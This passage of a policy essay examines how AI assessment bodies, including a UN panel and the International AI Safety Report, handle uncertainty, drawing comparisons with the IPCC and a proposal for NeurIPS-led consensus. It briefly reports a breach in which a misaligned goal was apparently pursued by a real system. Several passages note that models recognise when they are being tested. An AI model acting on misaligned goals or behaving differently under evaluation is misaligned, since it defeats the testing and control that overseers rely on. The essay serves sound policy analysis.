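The members did take the sensible precaution of separating what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. They did not predict a severe loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. They also did not treat their uncertainty as evidence that such systems would remain controllable. If investigators later revise the account of the breach, the part of the brief about more capable agents may still hold. Bengio's comment is more vulnerable to such a revision because it depends heavily on what happened in one case. He said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that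 allowed it had all come together in a real system.

How governments received the brief is harder to judge. Nobody asked them to approve or welcome it, so they did not have to take a position. Their silence could mean agreement, indifference or lack of time. The European Union got the kind of rapid assessment it had asked for, and cybersecurity was on its list. India had warned the co-chairs in June that risks should not become the panel's sole focus, and a first brief about loss of control probably did not reassure it. The Dialogue in May 2027 will be a better test, because delegations can then cite the brief, dispute it or ignore it in front of one another.

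### Evidence that may come too late

Both AI bodies say that policymakers face an *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The UN panel stresses the danger of waiting.

Bengio told the General Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, and companies release products without waiting for them. Early results may also conflict. The UN panel cites American research in which employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister could reasonably want another two years of data, but the technology covered by the first studies will be obsolete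 by then.

Tests of the systems themselves go out of date too. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once several models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show which is better. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may not predict how they behave outside tests.

The dilemma is real, but governments could use it to justify almost any measure, or any delay. Bengio suggested that they act on weaker evidence where the possible harm is very large, which is ordinary risk management. People would then argue about how large the harm could be, the question AI experts disagree on most.

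When Guterres launched the panel's report in July, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The report lists seven areas in which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and how much it could help non-state groups make biological weapons.

Climate negotiators faced a similar dilemma and acted before the science was certain. Governments signed the UNFCCC in 1992, three years before the IPCC could report that it had detected human influence in the temperature record. But the finding they had relied on stayed the same, and confidence in it grew with each assessment.

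| Year | Working Group I on the human contribution to warming |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could still be largely natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most recent warming (above 66%) |
| 2007 | *Very likely* (above 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence *extremely likely* the main cause (above 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming unequivocal |

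Governments that accepted the word "discernible" in 1995 watched critics attack the claim for six years without overturning it. In 2001, the panel presented them with a stronger version. The panel's standing could grow this way for three decades.

AI assessors have been publishing for less than three years, and their most quotable numbers soon go out of date. Some of their findings may still become better established. In February and again in July, the two bodies warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes safety testing less reliable. A delegation can check a warning like that against each new edition, but not a score on a test that nobody uses any more.

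### Ways of expressing doubt

Since the 2010 review, authors in all three IPCC working groups have followed common guidance on uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, and add a likelihood term, such as those in the table, when they can calculate the likelihood. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) credits this *calibrated* language with letting authors report disagreement honestly without forcing a consensus. Bommasani is a Stanford researcher who later helped write the 2026 AI Safety Report.

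The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, often sets out a range of outcomes instead. The 2026 edition says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It also uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more specific. The range reflects real uncertainty, but it is so wide that a delegation could use it to support almost any policy.

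The UN panel's executive summary describes risk in ordinary words. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. One delegate might read "may" as an even chance and another as a one-in-a-thousand chance.

In a disclaimer, the members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them necessarily endorses every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". They presumably meant "unanimous", and another week of editing would probably have caught the error. The larger problem is that the disclaimer covers the whole report, whereas an IPCC confidence rating applies to a single statement, so readers cannot tell which findings the members doubted.

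The panel could not simply assign probabilities as the IPCC does. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that researchers normally check a risk model against past events, such as flood records for a flood model, and the AI catastrophes that most worry them have not happened. But the panel could rate the evidence and the level of agreement behind each finding without such a record. This would take some extra meetings and would give delegations much more information than the disclaimer does.

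### A research conference as a source of consensus

Bommasani thinks the AI field lacks a way to form a scientific consensus on policy questions. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and Bengio's writers synthesise it, but in his view they are too busy to build agreement as well. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, to take on the job. He proposes three trials:

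- a standing working group that would meet throughout the year and report at the conference;
- a special track for papers that survey experts or examine conflicting evidence;
- debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after it.

He would begin with technical questions that delay policy, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on and how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

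Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who cannot agree on the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it. His argument is persuasive for the questions he picks, but less so for loss of control, where a conference debate is as likely to entrench opinions as to change them.

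A more serious weakness, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He compares this to the conflicts of interest that the conference already manages in peer review, but NeurIPS can't step aside from its sponsors the way a reviewer can step aside from a paper. Governments would also have no part in the process. A NeurIPS consensus might convince researchers but mean little to a delegation from a country with few people at the conference.

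Writing before the UN panel existed, he warned that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment opinion. NeurIPS would now do better to contribute to the panel than to compete with it. Regular surveys would be especially useful because they are quick and would show how many researchers hold each view. The panel's 40 members could then report that split instead of settling on wording they can all accept.

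Another forum already does something similar on a smaller scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) resulted from a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and updated a first version from the year before. Participants agreed on which research problems deserve priority, such as those raised by autonomous agents. That is easier than agreeing on how dangerous the agents are, because a researcher can support more work on a risk without believing it is large.

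### When to update, and how caution gets in

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. The participants did not agree on how often to revise a risk assessment, but most thought that revisions should be triggered by important new evidence and not by the calendar alone. Their examples included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a central assumption. With a fixed timetable, assessors may fall behind in a busy year and waste effort in a quiet one.

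The brief on the Hugging Face breach fits this approach, but the panel chose its subject without a published rule for what calls for a brief. A written list of triggers would protect the members from the charge that they respond only to incidents that suit their opinions. The seven working groups could watch for these triggers in their own fields. Unlike the IPCC's, they need not dissolve and start again after each report, though someone would have to pay for support staff.

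The workshop's participants saw the appeal of a body that, like the IPCC, combines the results of many independent models. But they thought the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. The criticism about pace fits sea level better than surface temperature, which has risen roughly as the panel projected. The participants expected an AI body to face similar pressure from developers and the states that host them.

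Government pressure only partly explains the IPCC's caution, since its own authors kept estimates of faster sea level rise out of their headline figures in 2007. Bommasani cites earlier critics who argued that a group seeking consensus tends to settle on expected outcomes, for which it has numbers, and to play down the extremes. The UN AI panel has no plenary of governments, yet Ressa described its findings as the least that its members were worried about. Removing government approval therefore speeds up a report but doesn't make it much bolder.

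Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several risk models with different assumptions and publishing where they disagree. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage expected from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still rank the same defence first, which is often what a minister needs to know. Workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep even its current models up to date. They also expected a trade-off between speed and trust, because a small group of specialists can revise its estimates within weeks, but governments that took no part in the work may not trust the result.
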